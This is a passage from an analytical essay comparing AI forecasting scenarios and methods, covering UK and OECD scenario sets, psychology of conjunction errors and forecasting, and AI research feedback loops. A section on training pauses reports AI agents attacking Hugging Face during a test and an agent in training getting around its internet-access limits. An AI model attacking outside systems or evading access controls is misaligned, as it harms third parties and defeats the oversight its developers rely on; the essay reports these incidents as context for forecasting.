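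The difference matters for the middle trajectory, in which progress continues at its current rate and AI can, by 2030, complete tasks that take an experienced person "a month or longer". Even if the time horizon doubles only every seven months, it would grow from 12 hours to a working month in about 27 months, by the spring of 2028. The team may have been right to discount the trend, and "or longer" could include much longer tasks, but a reader can't work out how much the team discounted it.

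The economic figures show the same problem. In "Augmented Growth", which the Government Office for Science describes as an economic boom, the economy could grow by up to a third over the 2030s. That is about 2.9% a year, compared with the 23% that GATE projects for world output in 2027 alone. Much of the gap probably comes from GATE's feedback between output and spending on AI. The British team instead assumed a pace of adoption for each scenario. In "Slow Burn", for example, AI spreads as fast as electricity did, and in "Augmented Growth" as fast as smartphones did. These assumptions are easier to understand than GATE's equations, but they don't show how much growth would change if firms adopted AI twice as fast. The government says it is developing further modelling.

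### How the health department used the scenarios

The government says departments have used the scenarios widely, and the update describes one case in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted them to examine its own strategies. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and reinterpreted access, security, adoption and cooperation for the health system. For example, cooperation came to include whether the UK would build its own AI or buy it from abroad. The department dropped jobs as a separate uncertainty but still examined the effects on its workforce.

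It then selected "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", extended each further into the future, and asked what would happen in each to patients, staff, the care system and equity. Officials interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible and complete. They coded the anonymised transcripts by theme and used the results to refine the stories.

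This is better evidence of use than a count of downloads, and the people interviewed had a real chance to change the department's version. But the department had contributed to the workshops for the update, and two of its staff supplied the case study. They don't name a policy the department adopted, dropped or changed as a result.

The selection also weakened the test. The Government Office for Science recommends testing a policy against all five scenarios, but the department left out both in which progress slows. A health service could easily plan on AI that saves staff time and then find that the AI needs constant supervision, a risk that "Slow Burn" would have tested. The department's reason was that the important question is how the health system will use advanced AI, not whether advanced AI will exist. That may prove correct, but it replaces one of the original uncertainties with a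 forecast.

### The OECD's four speeds of progress

The OECD's scenarios cover much less of society than the British ones. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes what AI could do, but not how it would affect jobs and politics. It reviews the uncertainties behind AI progress, such as whether larger models will keep improving and whether AI will learn to form lasting memories, and arranges the possible outcomes by speed of progress. In "Progress Stalls", the best AI of 2030 is much like that of 2025. In "Progress Slows", it handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and in "Progress Continues", it handles many professional tasks that take a month. In "Progress Accelerates", AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks.

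To make these descriptions comparable, the OECD team used nine indicators that the organisation had developed with AI researchers and psychologists. Each has five levels, and level 5 is roughly human performance. The slower two scenarios have these scores:

| Indicator | Late 2024 and "Progress Stalls" | "Progress Slows" |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 |
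| Creativity | 3 | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 |

*Metacognition* here means an AI's ability to check its own reasoning and to know what it doesn't know. The 2030 scores are hypothetical and come from the OECD team's judgement. Nine indicators with five levels each have 5⁹ combinations, or almost two million. The team assumed that the abilities would keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another, rather than trying to list every combination and rule some out. It then added two variants of each scenario in which those relative rates change. In "Simple Robots", for instance, progress slows but both physical scores still rise to 3.

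The OECD team also extrapolated trends to give the scenarios some concrete numbers. For "Progress Stalls", it doubled the time horizons of 2025 and held them there, which gives four hours for software tasks at a 50% success rate. For "Progress Slows", it assumed "each doubling taking 30% longer" and arrived at two days. Those words allow two calculations. Suppose the time horizon is two hours in October 2025 and has been doubling every seven months. If every later doubling takes 30% longer than seven months, or 9.1 months, the horizon reaches about 150 hours by mid-2030. If instead each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, the number of doublings *n* in those 57 months satisfies

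$$7 \times \frac{1.3^{\,n} - 1}{0.3} = 57$$

so *n* is about 4.7, and the horizon reaches about 52 hours. This is close to two days of 24 hours each, so the OECD team probably used the second calculation. The choice changes the result by a factor of three, and a reader who knows only the phrase could easily make the wrong one.

In "Progress Stalls", the lowest scenario in the OECD's February 2026 paper, the time horizon for software tasks is four hours in 2030. By the British government's figures, it was already 12 hours in the month the paper was published.

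Hobbs and colleagues list arguments for and against the scenarios, which makes them easier to dispute than a finished story. In favour of "Progress Slows", they point out that each new generation of OpenAI's main models has used about a hundred times more computing power than the last, so continued growth depends on enormous investment. Against it, they cite better algorithms, which halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. They conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four scenarios, and they assign no probabilities. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress. This conclusion is honest, but it gives little help to a finance ministry that has to divide one budget among the four scenarios.

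### The same experts in several exercises

OECD staff drafted the scenarios, and outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, contributed through interviews and reviews. Nine government delegations also commented. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of AI's capabilities and risks, and the OECD team thanks its writers for discussions and input. Because the two documents are not fully independent, any similarity in how they describe the future is weak evidence that either is right.

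The British and OECD scenarios are also connected. Dexter Docherty of the OECD contributed to the first British set, and Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, advised on the second. The UK was one of the nine delegations. A 15-word passage in "Take-Off" about what robots can do appears verbatim in the OECD's summary of "Progress Accelerates". Borrowing a good description saves work and makes the two sets easier to use together. But both sets include capable robots only in their fastest scenario, and this agreement probably reflects one judgement rather than two independent ones.

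## Experiments and role-play: what stories do to judgement and participation

The OECD team gave no probabilities for its four scenarios, so readers have to judge for themselves how likely each one is. Psychologists have been testing how well people make such judgements since the 1970s. Their best-known result is that adding a detail to a scenario can make it more convincing, even though the extra detail always makes the scenario less likely.

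### The conjunction error

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. The students then chose the more probable of two statements. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and the other was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The feminist bank teller got 85% of the votes, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any two events,

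$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

and a person whose estimates break this rule has made a *conjunction error*. The students seem to have judged how well each statement fitted Linda, and feminism fits her much better than banking does.

Tversky and Kahneman also found the error in bets that didn't use the word "probable", which critics have said people may understand in an everyday sense that has little to do with mathematics. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence could never win unless the shorter one had also come up, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it.

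Linda's case is about a personality, whereas scenarios are mostly about causes. Tversky and Kahneman therefore ran a version with forecasts for 1983. Some people estimated the probability of an outcome, and others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with something that might cause it:

| Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood | 3.1% |
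| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

The flood estimates came from 245 students. The estimates about diplomatic relations came from 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They rated the more detailed story more than three times as likely as the plain outcome. Each person saw only one version, as do most people who read a published scenario.

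The two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but the figures don't show which group was closer to the truth. The students who rated the plain flood may not have thought of earthquakes. If so, the story reminded the others of a real danger, and 2.2% was too low. Someone who learns about a new cause from a story should raise their estimate for the outcome itself and keep their estimate for the story below that.

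Researchers could use the same design on AI scenarios. One group would estimate the chance that the United States and China sign a treaty limiting AI by 2030. Another would estimate the chance that, by the same date, an AI-assisted cyberattack blacks out several cities and the two countries then sign such a treaty. A higher estimate from the second group would show that the story had distorted their judgement, because the attack and the treaty together cannot be more likely than the treaty.

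Some ways of asking the question help. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Changing the question reduced the errors:

| Form of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after estimating how many men are over 55 | 31% |
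| Number of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Number out of 100, and also estimating how many are over 55 | 11% |

A scenario team could borrow both changes by asking readers in how many of 100 possible futures the cyberattack happens, in how many the treaty happens, and in how many both happen. The improvement may well be smaller, because nobody can survey 100 futures the way they can survey 100 men. Pointing out the logic also improved answers much less in the Linda problem than in the heart attack problem.

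### A story made of ten likely steps

Suppose a story about AI has ten steps, and each is 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11%. Tversky and Kahneman point out that judging probabilities by such stories favours plans in particular. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps and fails in many different ways, each of them unlikely, so people tend to underrate failure.

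The 11% story can still be the best single guess. If every step stays 80% likely even after an earlier one has failed, any particular story in which exactly one step fails has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 2.7%. The original story, in which every step happens, is therefore the mode, like the date in AI 2027. But there are 45 ways for exactly two steps to fail, and together they have a probability of about 30%. The best guess for how many of the ten steps will fail is therefore two.

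A scenario's ending can be much more likely than the scenario itself. Suppose the probability that every step happens is 0.11, and the ending would also occur in half of the futures where some step fails. The ending's total probability is then 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.89, or about 55%. So a critic who shows that a scenario is improbable still has to show that other sequences of events don't lead to the same ending.

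### Tetlock's experts and the 158%

Scenario consultants promise to reduce overconfidence by making clients imagine why they might be wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which the economist Bryan Caplan summarised for Econlib (2006). The experts imagined several ways Canada might break up and several futures for the Japanese economy.

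Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when only one of the outcomes can happen. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Tetlock argues that an expert begins with the general idea of a break-up and then pictures more and more specific versions of it, such as Quebec leaving and Alberta then considering joining the United States. These vivid pictures make it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

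Rescaling the numbers afterwards wouldn't fix them. In an invented example, an expert starts with 80% for a united Canada, 15% for Quebec leaving alone and 5% for a wider break-up. After the exercise, the figures are 78%, 50% and 30%, which add up to 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but it also cuts the figure for a united Canada from 78% to 49%.

The real experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. If Canada had broken up, the same exercise would have seemed to improve their forecasts. But probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens, so that total is stronger evidence against the method than the loss of accuracy.

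Tetlock calls open-minded experts foxes and theory-driven ones hedgehogs. Foxes usually forecast better, partly because they respond more to evidence. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes who were surprised by an event changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, and hedgehogs by 19%. If the evidence should raise an estimate from 30% to 60%, a typical fox would raise it to 48% and a typical hedgehog to 36%.

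In the scenario exercise, however, the worst affected were foxes who specialised in the topic. They could probably imagine more routes to a break-up than anyone else, and they seem to have treated each one somewhat like new evidence. Hedgehogs scoffed at the strange hypotheticals, which protected them. This is a problem for AI scenarios because organisers like to invite open-minded specialists.

### Where scenarios seem to help

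The evidence on the other side includes a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, trained forecasters in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development for less than an hour a year. There is limited evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions, but Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the project's training a rare exception.

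The scenario course taught people to identify drivers, question their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases. It also taught them to make their probabilities add up to 100%, the rule Tetlock's experts had broken. Collins's conclusion covers both courses, so it doesn't show how much the scenarios contributed. A forecaster who learned only to check the total might have improved too. The two results are still compatible, because imagining more futures could improve forecasts when people then check the total and worsen them when they don't.

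Businesses more often cite Royal Dutch Shell, which had used scenario planning and came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) calls this perhaps the most famous case of scenario analysis and credits it with making the technique popular in business. But Shell is one company in one crisis, and people seldom hear about companies that planned carefully for a crisis that never came.

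Shell's experience suggests that scenarios can improve decisions without improving forecasts. Suppose a supply crisis has a 10% chance and would cost an unprepared company $1 billion. Preparing for it is worth up to $100 million. If a vivid story makes managers believe the chance is 16%, they will pay up to $160 million. If preparation costs $20 million, they still make the right choice, whereas they might have done nothing if they had never thought of the crisis. If it costs $130 million, the story leads them to spend more than it is worth. The error therefore matters least when precautions are cheap and most when a government has to choose between expensive ones.

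### Do energy storylines hide uncertainty?

In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, the engineer Granger Morgan describes why emissions are harder to predict further into the future. The world economy and geopolitics can change, poorer countries can develop faster or slower, people can use energy for different purposes, and technologies can become cheaper. In 2008, he and David Keith argued that detailed energy storylines mislead people about this uncertainty.

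The conjunction error explains why they might. A storyline must choose one state for each driver, so four storylines cover only four of the many possible combinations. Each added detail makes a storyline easier to picture but reduces the number of futures it covers. A reader who remembers four vivid worlds may treat the highest and lowest of them as the limits of what can happen, although some other combinations may lie well outside that range.

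Defenders reply that a storyline can stand for a family of futures that share its main features. The family can be fairly likely even if each member is not, because the members' probabilities add up. The SRES team used storylines this way, as with the many versions of A1. This is a good answer in principle, but most climate modellers ran one scenario per storyline, so their results left out the range within each family.

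Another reply is that authors can present several contrasting storylines so that nobody mistakes one for a forecast. This probably does stop people from fixing on a single future, but Tetlock's experiment suggests that it can also make them believe too strongly in all of the storylines at once. Contrasting storylines may also fail to cover the full range of possible futures. The SRES team, for example, left out every kind of collapse. Authors could reduce both problems by asking readers how likely it is that none of the storylines will come close to what happens.

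Morgan and Keith's criticism seems strongest when people use storylines to express uncertainty about a quantity, such as emissions in 2100. It matters less to an official who wants to know whether a flood-protection policy would work in both a rich and a poor society.

### Putting probabilities on written scenarios

The SRES team refused to say how likely its scenarios were, but some forecasters now combine stories with probabilities. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) described the hope that, with both, policymakers will be surprised less often by rare events and will know which preparations should come first. *Integrated strategic forecasting*, a summary of joint work by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, also argues for combining the two. Scenario planning lets policymakers explore sudden changes and rehearse trade-offs, but doesn't tell them which futures are more likely.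 A crowd of forecasters can supply probabilities, though only for narrow, carefully worded questions.

An invented example shows how scenarios and forecasts might fit together. A team writes a scenario in which public opposition stops the construction of data centres. It then asks forecasters whether three events from the story will happen by the end of 2028: a large American state bans new sites, a major electricity company refuses new connections, and an AI company cancels a project worth over $10 billion. Suppose the forecasters give each event a 40% chance. The probability of all three is about 6% if they are independent, and 40% if they always occur together. The team can use the narrow questions to decide which developments to watch, but to estimate how likely the scenario is, it also has to ask how the events depend on one another.

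The Forecasting Research Institute asks the experts on its LEAP panel to put probabilities on written AI scenarios. This avoids the problem of adding up separate events, but makes the wording of the question more important. If a scenario has ten independent features, each 80% likely, an expert asked whether all of them will happen should answer about 11%. Asked instead which of three scenarios will be closest to reality, the same expert might reasonably give this one 60%.

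With the second wording, the three answers must add up to 100%, so a total of 158% would be an obvious mistake. But if somebody prints "60%" beside a detailed story, readers could easily take it as the chance that the story will come true, when the expert meant only that the other two stories were further off.

### Forecasting from someone else's scenario

*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a different way of using stories to make forecasts. Each participant in a workshop on AI futures wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence. In groups of three, they then read one another's scenarios. Supposing that a story had come true up to a given stage, the readers estimated when superintelligence would arrive, how likely humanity was to lose power, and how likely a good future was.

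Suppose Ana writes a scenario in which AI agents do most of the programming at large companies by 2027 and superintelligence follows in 2030. Ben's median forecast for superintelligence is 2045. If seeing such agents in 2027 would move his median to 2032, he and Ana disagree mainly about whether agents will get that good by then, and both can watch for it. If his median would stay at 2045, they disagree about what such agents would lead to, and news about programming won't settle that.

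Tversky and Kahneman believe people make so many errors with cause-and-effect stories because they find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is given the cause than how likely both are together. The workshop asked for the more natural judgement, but Ben still has to do some arithmetic to get an overall forecast. If he thinks Ana's agents have a 30% chance of arriving on time, and that superintelligence by 2032 has a 50% chance if they do and a 5% chance if they don't, the result is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 19%.

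Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, thought the workshop's main value was getting people to do something they already wanted to do. The participants were therefore probably keener on scenarios than most people.

Romeo Dean and a co-organiser later ran a modified version of the workshop for a student group. They left out the forecasts based on each other's scenarios and thought this improved the workshop. Participants instead predicted AI's results on seven benchmarks, though the organisers decided afterwards that about three would have been enough. Somebody can grade a benchmark prediction a year later, but can grade Ben's answer about Ana's scenario only if that scenario happens. Neither the survey nor the organisers'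 impressions can show whether anybody's forecasts improved.

### Intelligence Rising

In role-play, participants produce the story through their decisions instead of writing it in advance. Avin, who favours this method over fiction, worries that popular stories can anchor people to extreme or misleading futures and crowd out more careful ones. Writers also like to give AI a robot's body, which is easier to show than software but draws attention away from the software.

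He helped to develop Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. Players form four teams, two representing countries and two representing technology companies, which might be the United States, China, Google and Tencent. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among technologies on a chart that shows how they depend on each other. Teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens, based partly on scores for each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

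Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. A specialist in drawing out expert judgement questioned the game's three senior facilitators about the lessons. They recalled that races to build AI destabilised the world and that players often negotiated international agreements, which came under strain. National governments and companies struggled to reconcile their interests, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

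Some of these patterns follow from the rules. The game puts its players in a race, so it can't show how likely a race is. Cyber power is one of the players' few resources, so it's unsurprising that cybersecurity kept coming up. The facilitators also decide what happens after each move. If they expect treaties to be fragile, treaties in the game will probably break more often, and the facilitators will then remember many broken treaties. The negotiations are more informative, because the players chose to hold them.

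The facilitators believe the game has shown participants how complex and uncertain AI governance is. They may well be right, since players who spend four hours trying to hold a treaty together probably learn something about treaties. But this is the facilitators' own assessment, and one of the game's purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. They left participants' evaluations to a separate publication. To establish a lasting effect, researchers would have to question players again months later and compare them with similar people still waiting to play.

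The AI 2027 team used its tabletop exercises to find plot ideas, and one surprising game is enough to supply one. Drawing general lessons takes many games that differ in a controlled way. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* mentions a type of policy game in which researchers change the conditions and compare the players' decisions. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators could allow treaty inspections in a randomly chosen half of the games and forbid them in the rest. If players signed agreements in 15 of 20 games with inspections and in 6 of 20 without, the difference would be hard to explain by chance or by how facilitators remembered the games. The result would still come from people who play for an afternoon and don't have to answer to voters or shareholders for what they sign.

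## How AI trajectories differ from emissions, and from one another, in drivers, feedback and timescale

An emissions team and an AI team can work in the same order and still have quite different problems, because AI changes much faster than emissions do. The main exercises compare as follows:

| Exercise | Order of work | Main drivers | Feedback included | Period covered | When built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
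| SRES | story-first | population, income, energy, land | no new climate policy | to 2100 | 1996–2000 |
| RCPs and SSPs | parallel | the same | policy added afterwards; no damage from warming | to 2100 | 2006–2016 |
| SCENES | story-first, from older scenarios | water use, climate | climate change prompts social change | to 2050 | 2007–2010 |
| Guadalentín | parallel | water, farming, tourism | emigration breeds emigration, in the stories only | to 2030 | workshops 2002–2003 |
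| AI 2027 | parallel | computing power, AI research, politics | AI speeds up AI research; rivalry; a slowdown branch | to 2027, endings to 2030 | January 2024–April 2025 |
| GATE | model-first | computing power, software, investment | output pays for chips and research | year by year, past 2034 | published 2025 |
| AI Futures Model | model-first | computing power, coding, research taste | AI speeds up AI research | to the end of takeoff | published December 2025, rerun twice in 2026 |
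| British government | list of uncertainties | capability, access, security, use, jobs, cooperation | rivalry; distrust reduces use | to 2030 | 2023, updated 2026 |
| Centre for Future Generations | list of uncertainties | nine yes-or-no parameters | automated AI research; rivalry | this decade | August 2024–April 2025 |
| OECD | list of uncertainties | scale, algorithms, memory | none calculated | to 2030 | published February 2026 |

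### Drivers and how well anyone has measured them

The drivers of emissions change slowly. In A2, the SRES storyline with the largest population, the world has 15.1 billion people in 2100, about two and a half times as many as in 2000. The world's AI computing capacity now grows by that factor in about nine months. Last year's statistics are therefore too old to start an AI forecast from, though an emissions team can use them without much harm.

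Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected estimates for most of AI's drivers:

| Driver | Growth per year | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 4–5 times | a record since 2010, but little data after 2024 |
| AI chips in total | 3.3 times | a recent estimate |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3–10 times | inferred, not observed |
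| Staff of leading companies | 2–3 times | headcounts that don't separate out researchers |
| AI companies' revenue | about 3 times | published infrequently |
| Training data | unknown | hardly any estimates of spending |

Investment has grown quickly too. The Government Office for Science reports that the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. Data centres' electricity use grew by only 17% in 2025, but a shortage of electricity can hold back all the other drivers.

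Governments have counted people and fuel for generations, whereas only the first row of the table has a record longer than a few years. The figure for algorithms is particularly weak, because researchers calculate it as the improvement that computing power can't explain. Suppose they estimate that a company used four times as much computing power and got the improvement expected from 12 times as much. They then credit algorithms with a threefold gain. If the company really used six times as much, the gain from algorithms was only twofold. Since companies now publish little about their training runs, such errors are hard to rule out.

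AI's drivers also depend on one another in a way that makes them hard to vary separately. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some discoveries may therefore be useful only to companies that keep buying more chips. To illustrate an extreme case, they write capability as

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

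where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is computing power. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles *C* from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more computing power. If AI is anything like this, a story in which chip supplies stall while software races ahead would be inconsistent.

The AI exercises disagree about what counts as a driver. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with 25 parameters and kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of one another. It dropped job losses because they follow from what AI can do, and it dropped chip shortages and public backlash because they act through other parameters. The British team had used the same general method, but its update made job losses a separate uncertainty. Both choices make sense, because CFG wanted factors that each add something new to a scenario,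 while a British ministry has to plan for unemployment even if it follows from other factors.

### How strong is the AI research loop?

SRES left out an obvious feedback, in which governments see the climate warming and cut emissions. The IPCC had asked for this omission in its 1992 scenarios and again in SRES, although its first set, in 1990, included scenarios with and without climate policy. In most AI exercises, the feedback from AI to AI research is the main driver of events.

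Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could accelerate progress by itself, without any growth in staff or in computing power for training. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and it requires

$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

The return to research, *r*, is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so *r* is about 1. The 
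factor *k* is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate *k* at 6.5. The remaining factor, *e*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. Given these values of *r* and *k*, *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The researchers estimated the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop would be too weak to sustain itself, though the researchers think it is getting stronger.

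This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, and research effort still grows threefold, *r* is ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, and the 9% from a fourfold gain would be enough. But the fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from people's impressions of their own work. A twofold gain would give only 4% a point, which is below the threshold in either case. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

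The futurist Ramez Naam put the shortfall much higher in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), estimating that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, that would correspond to a total productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points, rather than four times. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of research, each improvement was harder to find than the last, and the rate of AI progress showed no sign of rising.

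The last of these reasons has since weakened. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If both figures are right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

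The 1.9 is best treated as provisional. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's further caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. Cunningham works at METR, so the two analyses aren't fully independent.

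Even so, METR's results help interpret the surveys. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing. A forecasting model that treats such answers as a measure of research speed will probably greatly overstate the strength of the feedback loop.

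The companies' other measures have a similar weakness. Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code Anthropic published in May, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*, but some of that code may matter very little to the next model. More strikingly, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. A company has legal reasons to be careful in such a document, though Anthropic commits itself to little by writing "may".

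Progress can also accelerate without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new technique can raise the rate of progress once, after which the rate stays at its new level. Someone who fits a curve to the scores alone can't tell such a one-time increase from the start of a takeoff.

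A real feedback loop can also stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe *growth spurts*, which happen when AI improves only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, and a hundredfold improvement cuts it to $50.5 million, so overall efficiency never quite doubles, however good AI becomes at its half. This supports the objection in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that AI is very unlikely to soon take progress from twice its normal speed to a hundred times. METR, however, saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this finding and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

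### Feedback that slows progress

In 2026, AI companies also slowed some of their own work because of what their systems had done. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August. In September, it announced a broader pause because an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, says that Anthropic also paused some riskier training for several weeks.

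So far the pauses look too short to change the trajectory much. If the time horizon doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks leaves it about 8% shorter than it would have been. thezvi mentions in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers the same summer and autumn, so a company can pause some of its training and still progress faster than a year earlier.

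The exercises had very different amounts of room for such pauses:

- AI 2027 comes closest with its slowdown ending, though government leaders have a vote there. In 2026 the companies paused by their own decision, and the reason was security incidents.
- CFG listed the possibility that a company crosses one of its own safety thresholds and should therefore pause, but did not make this a core parameter. It was unsure whether the company would find a way to continue.
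- The OECD's "Progress Slows" could include the effect of a long pause, although its authors support the scenario mainly with the cost of larger models.
- Users of GATE can limit training runs, but the simulated world never responds to an incident by imposing a limit.
- The AI Futures Model's milestone dates have assumed since August 2026 that nobody chooses to slow down.

Leaving out this kind of feedback mattered less in SRES than it would for AI. A new climate law takes years to change a country's power stations, so researchers could add policy to a finished scenario, but an AI company can stop a training run on the day of an incident.

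Public opposition may slow AI for longer than the companies' own caution. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. CFG had considered public backlash but defined it as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to stop AI progress completely. That threshold is very high, since a few hundred residents may be enough to stop a data centre.

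### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People can also react to a forecast before any of it comes true. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. When customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Jedlička's *social singularity* is a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect advanced AI, whether or not the AI ever arrives.

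Expecting rapid AI progress could speed it up or slow it down. A company has a reason to hurry if it expects a rival to automate research soon. But in June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have an option to slow or pause AI development, largely because its leaders feared what would come next. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later asked the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. If the companies do slow down, a forecast of very fast progress may turn out to be wrong because people took it seriously.

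Evidence about the trajectory can have the same effect. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. The concern is plausible, but he acknowledged that the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. Emissions researchers seldom have this problem, because their models don't help anyone build coal plants faster.

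SRES made its projections conditional on nobody reacting, and the AI Futures Project now does the same. This avoids part of the difficulty, but anyone who wants to know what will happen still needs a separate forecast of how people will react.

### How much of the period passes during the work

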